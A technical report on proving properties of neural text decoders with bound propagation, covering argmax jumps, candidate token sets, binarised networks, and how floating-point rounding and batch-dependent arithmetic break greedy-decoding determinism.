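# Sound bound propagation through text decoders: argmax, sampling and autoregressive unrolling

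## What does it mean to verify a text decoder with bounds?

Neural network verification aims to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a given set. This set is usually infinite, while testing covers only a finite sample, so testing can find faults but can't prove there are none. Bound propagation is one of the main verification methods. It works through the network layer by layer, computing at each layer a simpler set that contains every value the layer could take. If the final set contains only acceptable outputs, the network behaves as required on every input in the original set.

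In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) traces the idea to abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. He dates the first papers that applied interval bounds to neural networks to 2018. Much of the work since then has concerned image classifiers, but this report covers networks that generate text.

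A text decoder is a network that turns a vector or a prompt into text. The vector may come from an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an input to a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from it. Verifying the decoder means determining whether a property holds for the text it writes from every point in an input region Z. This region could be all latent vectors within some distance of a given one, or all points on the line segment between two of them. For a prompt, it could be all small perturbations of the numbers that encode the prompt. The property may concern the text itself (a certain word never appears) or a second network's output on that text (a classifier labels it harmless).

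### The decoding loop

A decoder generates tokens, typically words or pieces of words, from a finite vocabulary V. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in V, and a selection rule uses these scores to choose one token. The decoder then looks up that token's embedding, a fixed vector that represents it, and uses this vector as part of the input to the next step.

Write z for the latent vector, e(v) for the embedding of token v, and yₜ for the token emitted at step t. The logits at step t are

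ℓₜ = f(z, e(y₁), …, e(yₜ₋₁)),

where f is the network and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ is the prefix, the tokens emitted so far. Greedy decoding emits the token with the highest logit:

yₜ = argmax ℓₜ(v), taken over all v in V,

with some fixed rule for ties, such as preferring the token that comes first in the vocabulary. The loop ends when the decoder emits a token that marks the end of the text, or after a maximum of T steps.

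The cap T matters for verification because a text decoder stops at a point that depends on the tokens it has picked. Albarghouthi observes that the loop in a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time, causes little trouble, because the input's length fixes the number of rounds and the loop can be written out as a network without loops. With a cap, a text decoder can emit padding after the end marker so that every text has length T.

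Greedy decoding is deterministic, so each z yields exactly one text, D(z) = (y₁, …, y_T). The verification problem is to prove

φ(D(z)) for every z in Z,

where φ is the required property. If the property is the verdict c of a classifier C, this becomes C(D(z)) = c for every z in Z.

Many systems pick tokens at random instead. They convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function,

pₜ(v) = exp(ℓₜ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓₜ(u)), with the sum over all u in V,

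and draw yₜ from that distribution. The exponential is an increasing function, so the token with the highest logit is also the most probable one, and greedy decoding gives the same result on logits as on probabilities. Under sampling, though, z determines only a probability distribution over texts, and one has to restate the property before there is anything definite to prove.

### Interval and linear bounds on a small function

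A function with two neurons is enough to show how bounds work. ReLU, the most common activation function in this literature, replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(a) = max(a, 0). Let x range over [-1, 1] and consider

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x).

One of the two terms is always zero and the other equals |x|, so g(x) = |x| and its true range is [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic, the form of bound propagation that needs the least computation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network. In a weighted sum, a positive weight keeps the limits in order and a negative weight swaps them. For an increasing function such as ReLU, the new limits are the function's values at the old ones. Here -x lies in [-1, 1], just as x does, so each ReLU lies in [0, 1] and the sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper limit is twice what it should be, because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend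 on the same x. For the sum to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1, which would need x = 1 and x = -1 at the same time. Albarghouthi gives an even simpler example, a network that computes x + (-x). Its output is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives [-1, 1] when x ranges over [0, 1].

Linear bounds keep the dependence. For each neuron they store a straight line above its output and a straight line below it, both written as functions of x. Suppose the input a of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The lowest line that stays above ReLU on this range joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

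ReLU(a) ≤ u(a - l) / (u - l).

With l = -1 and u = 1, the first neuron gets the upper bound 0.5x + 0.5 and the second gets -0.5x + 0.5. Adding them cancels x and leaves 1. Zero is a valid lower bound for both neurons, so the result is [0, 1], which is exact. The method gains precision by adding the two lines as functions of x before maximizing the total over the region.

The lower line for each neuron can be any line αa with α between 0 and 1, since all of these lie on or below ReLU. If the first neuron uses slope α and the second slope β, the lower bound on g is (α - β)x, and its minimum over [-1, 1] is -|α - β|. Equal slopes give 0, the true minimum, while slopes of 1 and 0 give -1. All of these bounds are correct, so a program can search for the best one. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, compare two widely used methods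 that choose the slopes differently. DeepPoly picks each slope by a simple rule, while α-CROWN improves the slopes step by step with gradient descent, which takes more computation.

Interval and linear bounds both use a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that replaces the exact one. For a single ReLU on [-1, 1], the exact set is the function's graph, which is a bent line. Intervals replace it with a rectangle of area 2. Linear bounds that use the tightest upper line and a lower line of slope 0 enclose an area of 1. The smallest convex set that contains the graph is a triangle of area 0.5. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) Relaxations with smaller areas tend to give tighter results, but they take more computation to carry through a deep network.

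Three properties of g show what these bounds can and cannot settle.

| Property for all x in [-1, 1] | True? | Interval bound [0, 2] | Linear bound [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) ≤ 2.5 | yes | proved | proved |
| g(x) ≤ 1.5 | yes | unknown | proved |
| g(x) ≤ 0.5 | no | unknown | unknown |

A method is sound if it never certifies a property that some input in the region violates. Interval arithmetic is sound even though [0, 2] is wider than necessary, because that interval contains every value g can take. Widening a bound can lose a proof but can never create a false one, because if every number in the wider set is acceptable, so is every number in the smaller set inside it. A bound of [0, 0.9] would be tighter than either column of the table but unsound, because it excludes g(1) = 1 and would lead to the false conclusion that g stays below 0.95. Soundness also carries over from layer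 to layer. If each step's bound contains everything that can result from the previous bound, the final bound contains everything the network can produce.

In the second row, the property is true, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval and linear bounds alone are incomplete, so a failed check does not show that the property is false.

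More computation can often make a verifier complete. Suppose we cut the region at x = 0 and apply interval arithmetic to each half. On [-1, 0] the first neuron is always zero and the second lies in [0, 1]; on [0, 1] the roles are reversed. Both halves give [0, 1], so interval arithmetic is now exact, and testing the endpoint x = 1 gives the counterexample for the third row. Complete verifiers make such cuts systematically, and Le and colleagues note that these verifiers often run fast bound propagation inside the search to discard cases early. The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with every neuron whose sign the bounds don't determine.

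A classifier's label is the index of its largest output, so the bounds prove label y if the lower bound on y's output exceeds the upper bound on every other output. In Albarghouthi's example, the output ranges [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4] prove that the network chooses the second label. The ranges [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4] overlap, so verification fails even if the network never chooses the first label.

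### Image decoders

Bound propagation already works for decoders that produce images. The method connects the decoder's output to a classifier's input and verifies the two as one network over a region of latent vectors. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) stated the idea early, in *Verification of Neural Networks*. They asked that, for most random latent points, every nearby point should also generate an image that the classifier labels correctly. They judged this check out of reach for the verifiers of the day, because a single local proof on a medium-sized network took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes and their definition called for tens of thousands of proofs. They searched for violations instead, and found some within a minute.

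A year later, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev verified such a combined network over a narrower region in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020). Their method, ApproxLine (called GenProve in later work), takes the straight segment between two encodings as its input region. If the two encodings come from a photograph of a face and its mirror image, the decoder turns the points in between into pictures of the head at intermediate angles. The property to verify is that an attribute detector, which classifies forty features such as baldness, gives the same answer along the whole segment.

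A segment is easier to propagate exactly than most regions. An affine layer, which only multiplies by weights and adds constants, maps a segment to another segment, so computing the two endpoints is enough. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever the input of some neuron crosses zero. Cutting the segment at those points leaves straight pieces, and the list of their endpoints describes the layer's output exactly. An earlier method, ExactLine, does only this. On a decoder the list can become too long to store, because a good decoder bends the segment into a complicated curve through the space of images. ApproxLine therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a box that contains them and propagates the box with interval arithmetic, while keeping the longer pieces exact.

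Mirman and colleagues illustrate the step on a chain of four segments in the plane, with corners at (1, 2), (-1, 3), (-1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). A ReLU layer cuts the first and third segments in half, making six pieces. The first five are close together, so one box with opposite corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5) can replace them. Each piece has a weight, the share of the original segment that it came from, and the box inherits the total weight of its pieces, 0.6. Every point in the box satisfies the property, which proves that at least 60 percent of the original segment does too. The remaining piece contains a point that violates the property. The method can thus return a guaranteed range for the fraction of inputs that satisfy the property even when some do not.

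Convex relaxations fail badly on this problem. A convex set that contains the two end images must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, a blur of two faces that the decoder would never produce. The classifier may give this blur any label, so the proof fails.

Experiments by Mirman and colleagues support this. They used 64-by-64-pixel photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with a decoder of 74,128 neurons and a detector of 24,676. Over 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, ApproxLine bounded the average fraction of consistent points to within 0.002 in under 30 seconds. A fast convex method proved nothing. The exact method often ran out of graphics memory, and random sampling often hit the one-minute limit before it reached the same precision. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, two more precise convex methods also proved nothing. The exact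 method succeeded there but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

For one photograph and its mirror image, the method proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed constant along the entire segment with each of four autoencoders. When the segment added a mustache to a face, 30 of the 40 stayed constant. The "no beard" attribute kept its value on only part of the segment, a fraction the method bounded between 0.83522 and 0.83528. A segment has no width, so these proofs don't cover points a small step to either side of it.

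In the same year, *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) used a different technique to verify a decoder over full-dimensional regions. The decoder came from an MNIST autoencoder and was a convolutional network with about 10,000 activations, not trained to be easy to verify. The region was a box around a digit's encoding, and its size in each direction was a multiple of the standard deviation that the encoder assigned to that coordinate. The property was that the squared error between the original digit and its reconstruction stayed below 40.97, the median squared distance from a digit image to the nearest one with a different label.

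The relaxation describes the output b = ReLU(a) by the inequalities b ≥ 0, b ≥ a and b(b - a) ≤ 0, which together force b to equal the larger of 0 and a. The method then adds these inequalities, each with a non-negative weight, to the quantity being bounded and searches for the weights that give the smallest upper bound. Earlier work had applied semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, to this problem, but standard solvers needed memory that grew with the fourth power of the number of neurons. The new solver's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of activations. Any choice of non-negative weights gives a valid upper bound, so stopping the search early can make the bound looser but not unsound.

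Interval arithmetic verified half of the test digits at a radius of about 0.01 standard deviations, while the semidefinite method verified half at about 0.5. Dathathri and colleagues also attacked the decoder by searching for latent vectors that break the property. No sound method can verify a digit for which a violation exists, so the attack puts an upper limit on the share of digits that can be verified. Up to a radius of 0.1, the semidefinite method came close to that limit. However, in their tests on image classifiers, its bounds grew looser as the networks grew larger, even when memory was sufficient.

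Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, built on GenProve's segments but objected that points between two encodings may not decode to the intended images. The face's apparent gender may change along a segment between two poses, and a segment between a picture and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may pass through one rotated by 90. Their system, GCERT, retrains the generator so that each direction in latent space gradually changes one feature. With the exact segment method, a complete check of an MNIST classifier then took under four seconds per image. The guarantee still depends on the retrained generator covering the intended changes and no others.

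*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) joins an image decoder to a network that steers a simulated car. It divides the latent space into convex regions, each corresponding to a control action such as turning left, and uses a bound-propagation tool to check that the controller chooses a suitable action throughout a region.

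The most recent example is the October 2026 paper by Le and colleagues, who verified decoders that rebuild images from noisy radio signals. Their property is a limit on the average absolute pixel error, and they encode the absolute value as ReLU(r) + ReLU(-r), the function g from the example above. The networks are small, with 7,700 to 143,400 parameters, but plain interval arithmetic still certified nothing. For the largest decoder, linear bounds were also useless until the researchers retrained it to be less sensitive to changes in its input. An error in estimating the radio channel rotates all the signal values by the same angle. Describing the region more accurately, with this rotation as one shared unknown, raised the number of certified cases from 19 to 192 out of 350. In 300 transmissions over a real radio link, the largest error was 0.082, compared with a certified limit of 0.128.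 Le and colleagues leave decoders built on attention, the core mechanism of current language models, to future work.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that their pipeline could support text if one replaced the image generator with a text generator. They do not discuss how the text generator would pick its tokens, and that step complicates the substitution. An image decoder computes all its pixels in a single pass through a fixed series of continuous operations, so a sufficiently small change in z produces only a small change in the image. The pipelines above sometimes turn scores into a label or a yes-or-no answer, but only at the very end, where the verifier compares bounds and no later layer takes the result as input. A text decoder applies the argmax at every generation step, so yₜ jumps from one token to another as z moves across Z, and its embedding e(yₜ) goes into the computation of every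 later token.

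## Does the jump in token selection rule out sound bounds?

The jump in token selection does not rule out sound bounds. A sound bound has to contain every value that a step can produce, and this does not require the step to be continuous. Argmax turns a set of possible logits into a set of possible tokens, and any list that includes all of those tokens is a sound bound. However, some techniques that work well on continuous networks fail because of the jump, which also makes a proof about a text decoder unusually sensitive to rounding errors.

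### The candidate set

A toy decoder has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a single latent number z in [-1, 1]. At the first step there is no prefix, so the logits depend only on z. Below, each token's letter also stands for its logit.

| Token | Logit | Range over [-1, 1] | Smallest value of A minus this logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 0.5z | [0.5, 1.5] | – |
| B | 0.8 - 0.5z | [0.3, 1.3] | -0.8 |
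| C | 0.2z | [-0.2, 0.2] | 0.7 |
| D | 0.6 + 0.5z | [0.1, 1.1] | 0.4 |

Greedy decoding emits B when z is below -0.2 and A when z is above it. At z = -0.2 both logits equal 0.9, and the tie-breaking rule selects A because it comes earlier in the vocabulary. The chosen token is therefore a piecewise constant function of z with a single jump at z = -0.2.

A verifier has to work this out from bounds. Interval arithmetic shows that A is never below 0.5 and C is never above 0.2, so the decoder cannot emit C. The upper bounds of B and D are 1.3 and 1.1, both above 0.5, so interval arithmetic cannot exclude either. The candidate set, which contains the tokens that the computed bounds cannot rule out as the next token, is therefore {A, B, D}.

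In general, the verifier removes a token v from the candidate set if it finds another token u such that

ℓ(u) - ℓ(v) > 0 for every z in Z,

where a positive lower bound on the difference is enough to establish the inequality. If u beats v everywhere, v is not the argmax anywhere, so the verifier never removes a token that the decoder could emit. This makes the candidate set sound, however many jumps the region contains.

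Intervals keep D because they don't record that both logits depend on the same z. Subtracting the two formulas before bounding them removes the problem:

A - D = (1 + 0.5z) - (0.6 + 0.5z) = 0.4.

A scores 0.4 higher than D at every point, so D is never the argmax. Verifiers for classifiers also compare outputs by their differences. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes the usual construction, which adds one more affine layer to the network to subtract every other output from the expected label's output. The verifier then only needs to show that all the differences are non-negative.

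The same subtraction gives A - B = 0.2 + z, which runs from -0.8 to 1.2, so neither token scores higher throughout the region. The candidate set is now {A, B}. The decoder emits each token somewhere in the region, so no sound method could return a smaller set.

Comparing tokens in pairs does not always give the smallest set. Suppose the vocabulary had a fifth token, E, with a constant logit of 0.85. A's logit falls below E's when z is less than -0.3, and B's does when z is more than -0.1, so neither token alone rules out E. But the logits of A and B average 0.9 at every z, so the larger is always at least 0.9 and the decoder never emits E. A verifier could prove this by bounding the average, or by splitting the region at -0.2 and comparing E with B on the left and with A on the right. If it does neither, the set is still sound but includes E unnecessarily.

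If only one candidate remains, the decoder emits that token throughout the region, so no jump occurs. If several remain, the verifier must account for the embedding of each one when the decoder feeds the token back.

### What the jump does defeat

Some verifiers rely on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains how such a constant can certify a classifier. At one input, the verifier compares the margin by which the winning output leads each rival with the margin's Lipschitz constant multiplied by the radius of the region around that input. If the margin is larger, that rival cannot exceed the winning output anywhere in the region. The check takes milliseconds per input.

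This works on the toy decoder's logits. The lead of A over B is 0.2 + z, which has Lipschitz constant 1. At z = 0.5 the lead is 0.7, so A stays ahead of B at every point less than 0.7 away, which is exactly the distance to the flip. (C and D never overtake A.)

The method fails when it needs a constant for the whole step from z to the embedding of the chosen token. Suppose e(A) and e(B) are a distance of 1 apart. The decoder emits A at one of the points -0.2 and -0.201 and B at the other. These points differ by 0.001, so K must be at least 1,000. For two points a millionth apart on opposite sides of the flip, K must be at least a million. No finite constant works for a region that contains the flip. A Lipschitz bound for a deep network usually multiplies the constants of its layers, so if one step has no finite constant, neither does the product. The candidate set avoids this problem because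 it lists the possible embeddings without using the distance between the inputs that lead to them.

The jump also interferes with gradient-based tightening. α-CROWN, for instance, needs the gradient of the final bound with respect to the slopes of its relaxation. The embedding of the chosen token has zero derivative with respect to z except at the flip, where it has no derivative. The candidate set also changes only in jumps as the slopes vary. Suppose that, in a larger network, the first lower bound on A - D is -0.3. Better slopes might raise it to -0.1, but D would still be a candidate, so the later steps would receive the same set of embeddings and the final bound would not move. The final bound changes only when the lower bound on A - D passes zero and D leaves the set. Its gradient therefore provides no information about how to adjust the slopes before the argmax.

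A verifier can work around this by optimising an intermediate target, the lower bound on A - D. This bound varies continuously with the slopes, so gradient descent can raise it directly, one pair of tokens at a time. But this optimises each step to exclude tokens, whether or not excluding them helps to prove the property of the finished text.

### Verified networks that jump in every layer

Binarised neural networks provide experimental evidence that jumps are compatible with sound verification. These networks restrict their weights and activations to two values, which saves memory and computation. Their activation function is

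sign(a) = 1 if a ≥ 0, and -1 otherwise.

When only two candidate tokens, A and B, remain, argmax depends only on the sign of the difference between their scores. The decoder emits A if sign(score(A) - score(B)) = 1 and B otherwise. A binarised network applies the sign function, with the same jump, at every hidden neuron.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translates an entire binarised network, together with the negation of the property to be proved, into a Boolean formula. A SAT solver then searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula, and either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists. The translation is exact, so the method is sound and complete.

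*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) made this approach much faster with a system called EEV. In its networks each weight is 1, -1 or 0 and each activation is 0 or 1, so a neuron outputs 1 if enough of its inputs match the values it responds to. Suppose a neuron needs three matches out of five. Once the solver has found three, the output must be 1 whatever the other two inputs are. If the output is already fixed at 0 and the solver has found two matches, none of the other three inputs can match. EEV's solver keeps these counts directly, whereas earlier solvers first expanded each count into many simple clauses. EEV does not need to approximate the jump.

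Jia and Rinard tested the system on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, the verifier tried to prove that changing every pixel by up to ε cannot alter the label. They compared their results with published results for an exact verifier of ReLU networks with the same architecture. The table shows results for the smaller of two architectures. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

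| Images and ε | Mean time, binarised | Mean time, ReLU | Proved, binarised | Proved, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.016 s | 5.47 s | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.015 s | 7.12 s | 66.4% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.027 s | 66.08 s | 26.1% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.033 s | 60.67 s | 18.9% | 20.3% |

Across both architectures, verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binarised networks than for the ReLU networks. The solver for the binarised networks decided every case within the 120-second limit, while the ReLU verifier timed out on up to 24 percent of cases. The binarised networks have lower shares in the "proved" columns partly because they misclassify more unaltered images. At ε = 2/255, the small binarised network classified 46.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 61.1 percent for its ReLU counterpart.

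The speed came largely from training the networks to be easy to verify. For the larger MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the solver averaged 2,443 seconds per image on a sample of 40 and reached the one-hour limit on at least one. When Jia and Rinard added a training penalty that kept the neurons' counting thresholds low, the average fell to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.9 to 96.3 percent. So exact verification is possible despite the jumps, but it can be slow.

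Unlike a fully binarised network, a text decoder has real-valued layers between one argmax and the next. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) covers a closer case, networks that are only partly binarised, by adding the sign function to Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks. Exact encodings of argmax with integer variables similarly divide the problem into cases. Binarised networks remain a standard test for verifiers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes binarised traffic-sign classifiers among its benchmarks.

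### Smooth substitutes for argmax

One might try to avoid the jump by replacing argmax with a smooth function. The simplest candidate is a softmax-weighted embedding. In place of the embedding of one token, the decoder feeds back the average

Σ p(v) e(v), with the sum over all v in V,

where p(v) is the softmax probability of v. Every part of this modified decoder is continuous, so ordinary bound propagation applies to it from beginning to end.

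Replacing argmax with softmax produces a proof about a different decoder. At z = 0, the toy logits are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and softmax gives the four tokens weights of about 0.35, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.23. The modified decoder feeds back a mixture of all four embeddings, while the original feeds back e(A) alone. Suppose the next step emits a forbidden word exactly when the weight on e(A) exceeds 0.9. The softmax weight of A rises with z to a maximum of about 0.45 at z = 1, so a verifier could correctly prove that the modified decoder never emits the word. The original decoder gives A a weight of 1 whenever z is at least -0.2, so it emits the word on 60 percent of the region.

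Dividing the logits by a small number called the temperature before applying softmax brings the weights closer to 0 and 1. At z = 0 and a temperature of 0.1, the weight of A rises to 0.87. But at the flip, A and B have equal logits and so get equal weights at every temperature, and the modified decoder feeds back a mixture that the original never produces. Lowering the temperature also makes the softmax curve steeper near the flip, and its Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0.

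Gumbel-softmax is a variant for decoders that sample. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and then applies softmax at a chosen temperature. Taking the argmax of the noisy logits instead would give an exact sample from the original softmax probabilities. The noise does not depend on the network, so a program can hold it fixed and differentiate the result with respect to z. But the output is still a mixture of embeddings, and a proof for one draw of the noise does not cover other draws.

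Straight-through gradients leave the decoder unchanged. The program applies argmax when it generates text, and treats that step as a smooth function only when it computes gradients. It can then search for a counterexample by repeatedly moving z in the direction that seems most likely to violate the property. Any violation it finds is real, because the text came from the actual decoder. With softmax-weighted embeddings or Gumbel-softmax, one has to check a suspected counterexample by running the original decoder on it.

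A failed search for a counterexample does not prove that a network is robust, as Jia and Rinard's experiments on binarised networks show. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 using straight-through gradients that treated the sign function as linear between -1 and 1 and flat outside that range. The network still classified 22.8 percent of the test images correctly under attack. Jia and Rinard's exact verifier found that only 11.1 percent were robust, so the attack had missed a counterexample for about half of the images that survived it.

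They then replaced the straight line with a smooth curve and adjusted its steepness at the start of each round of training to make the attacks succeed as often as possible. For the network trained this way, the two figures were much closer, at 24.7 and 20.1 percent. A better substitute gradient thus makes the search more informative, but the exact verifier was still needed to measure how much the search missed.

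### Ties and rounding

So far the toy decoder has computed with exact real numbers. Real programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result of nearly every operation. The resulting errors are tiny for most networks, but when the top scores are nearly tied, even a tiny error can change which token argmax selects.

BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the toy decoder computes each logit exactly and rounds it to BF16 at the end. At z = -0.2005, the exact logits are A = 0.89975 and B = 0.90025, so the decoder should emit B. But both round to 230/256, and the tie rule picks A. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would correctly prove that the decoder emits B for every z in [-1, -0.2001], yet the program emits A at z = -0.2005. An error of this size would be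 imperceptible in the brightness of an image pixel, but here it changes the first word, so every later step starts from a different prefix.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to properties that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had declared proved. MIPVerify describes a ReLU network with linear constraints and integer variables. Jia and Rinard took images that it had certified as robust and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then had the verifier produce a nearby image on which the correct label barely won, and randomly changed that image's pixels by at most 0.0000002 until the program running the network gave the wrong label.

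They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images against the implementation with the largest rounding errors.

Incomplete verifiers have some protection against rounding errors, because their loose bounds leave a gap between the properties they can certify and those that barely hold. CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, certified none of the darkened MNIST images. But Jia and Rinard constructed a network for which CROWN also gave a false certificate, and found counterexamples with all five implementations. They warn against trying to fix this by verifying a slightly larger region than needed, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any amount.

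Szász and colleagues explicitly distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed program computes. The two differ because the result of floating-point addition depends on precision and order. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴, computed from left to right, gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

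Szász and colleagues built neurons that compute such sums and used them as hidden switches in an MNIST classifier. With the switch for 32-bit arithmetic, the network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including DeepPoly and descendants of CROWN, and all ten missed this switch. All ten also missed the hardest of the switches based on the order of addition, although that switch did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried.

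These failures involve either inputs chosen to lie on a decision boundary or networks built to deceive. The danger seems smaller for ordinary classifiers. Murray searched for counterexamples among the certified test images of three normally trained networks, at the usual perturbation sizes, and found none. Counterexamples appeared only after Murray added a large constant to every neuron of the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. This hardly changes the network in exact arithmetic but magnifies its rounding errors about a million times. A real-number verifier certified 9,549 MNIST images for the altered network, and at least 24 of them had counterexamples.

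### Different texts at temperature zero

Text decoders are more vulnerable to jumps in argmax than classifiers because they apply it hundreds or thousands of times per text, and one near-tie between tokens can change everything that follows. Greedy decoding, usually called temperature zero in language-model software, in principle gives the same text every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab used this setting to request 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It received 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

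The main cause was the batch size, the number of requests that the server handled together. The software adds up numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the logits for one user's prompt depend slightly on how busy the server is. The effect need not grow with batch size. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one Qwen3-8B prompt produced the same text alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but different text from token 58 onwards in a batch of 8.

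Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With BF16, the standard deviation across the twelve combinations was 9 percentage points for one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. With 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations were zero. At one point where two runs diverged, the probabilities in the first run were 49.75 percent for "know" and 43.91 percent for "have". In the second run, they were 46.64 percent for "know" and 46.65 percent for "have".

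Changing the number format has a larger effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, and found that 49 to 100 percent of prompts led to different texts, depending on the model and the task. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts diverged, and in 30 of those the two largest logits were exactly equal in BF16 where the texts diverged. Exact ties are thus common in the arithmetic that language models use, even if they might seem a technicality when z is a real number.

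How much this matters depends on the property being proved. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model wrote identical code in the two formats only 26.2 percent of the time, but both versions passed or both failed the tests in 97.6 percent of cases. A proof that a decoder emits one exact text is therefore much more fragile than a proof that its text has some broader property, as long as the verifier covers every text that rounding could produce.

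### Margins and deterministic arithmetic

One repair is to require a safety margin before excluding a token. If every computed logit lies within E of its exact value, the difference between two logits can be wrong by at most 2E. The verifier should then remove v only if some other token u satisfies

ℓ(u) - ℓ(v) > 2E for every z in Z.

For the toy decoder, rounding to BF16 changes a logit by at most E = 1/256, so 2E is about 0.008. A's logit still exceeds C's by at least 0.7 and D's by at least 0.4, and the candidate set remains {A, B}. On the smaller region [-1, -0.2001], B's lead over A shrinks to 0.0001, which is less than 2E, so the verifier now keeps A as a candidate and no longer proves the false claim. The verifier need not predict how the program resolves a near-tie, because the candidate set can hold both tokens.

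Near-ties seem to be rare enough for this to be practical, at least for a single prompt. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) counted the tokens whose logits were within a given distance of the highest one, a count much like the size of a candidate set. At steps where changing the batch size did not change the token, an average of only 1.04 to 1.07 tokens, including the top one, were within 0.25 of the highest logit. At the 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps where the token did change, the average was about 2. Even so, if the rate were 0.5 percent and the steps were independent, a 100-token text would have a 39 percent chance of containing at least one such change.

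For a proof, E has to be a guaranteed maximum over the whole input region, and measurements on sample prompts cannot supply that. Murray derived such a guarantee for ordinary feed-forward networks. An input x passes if, for every rival label,

m(x) - Lε - (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m(x) is the computed lead at x, L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead in exact arithmetic, ε is the radius of the region, E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the lead at x, and E₂ bounds that effect at every other point of the region. Rounding makes the floating-point network's output jump even between neighbouring inputs, so the network has no Lipschitz constant and Murray bounds rounding separately. E₁ and E₂ hold for any order of addition.

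In 32-bit arithmetic, this guarantee reduced the share of certified images from 95.7 to 95.5 percent on MNIST and from 46.1 to 18.9 percent on CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0 percent. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's method certified nothing. It also excludes activation functions that introduce rounding errors, so it does not yet apply to the 16-bit language models in the measurements above.

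The other repair is to make the program's arithmetic reproducible. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 completions were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for a later version of this approach. Individual operations can slow down far more. *CoRun* (2026) measured a slowdown by a factor of up to 36.2 for matrix multiplication, and proposes padding and scheduling the requests to obtain deterministic output with less overhead.

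Chu and colleagues reduce the computation by using deterministic arithmetic to repeat only the steps with a small margin. They repeated 15 to 19 percent of steps for two of their models and about half for a reasoning model. All three models then produced fully reproducible texts in the tests. However, they chose the margin threshold by trial, so this experimental result doesn't guarantee reproducibility.

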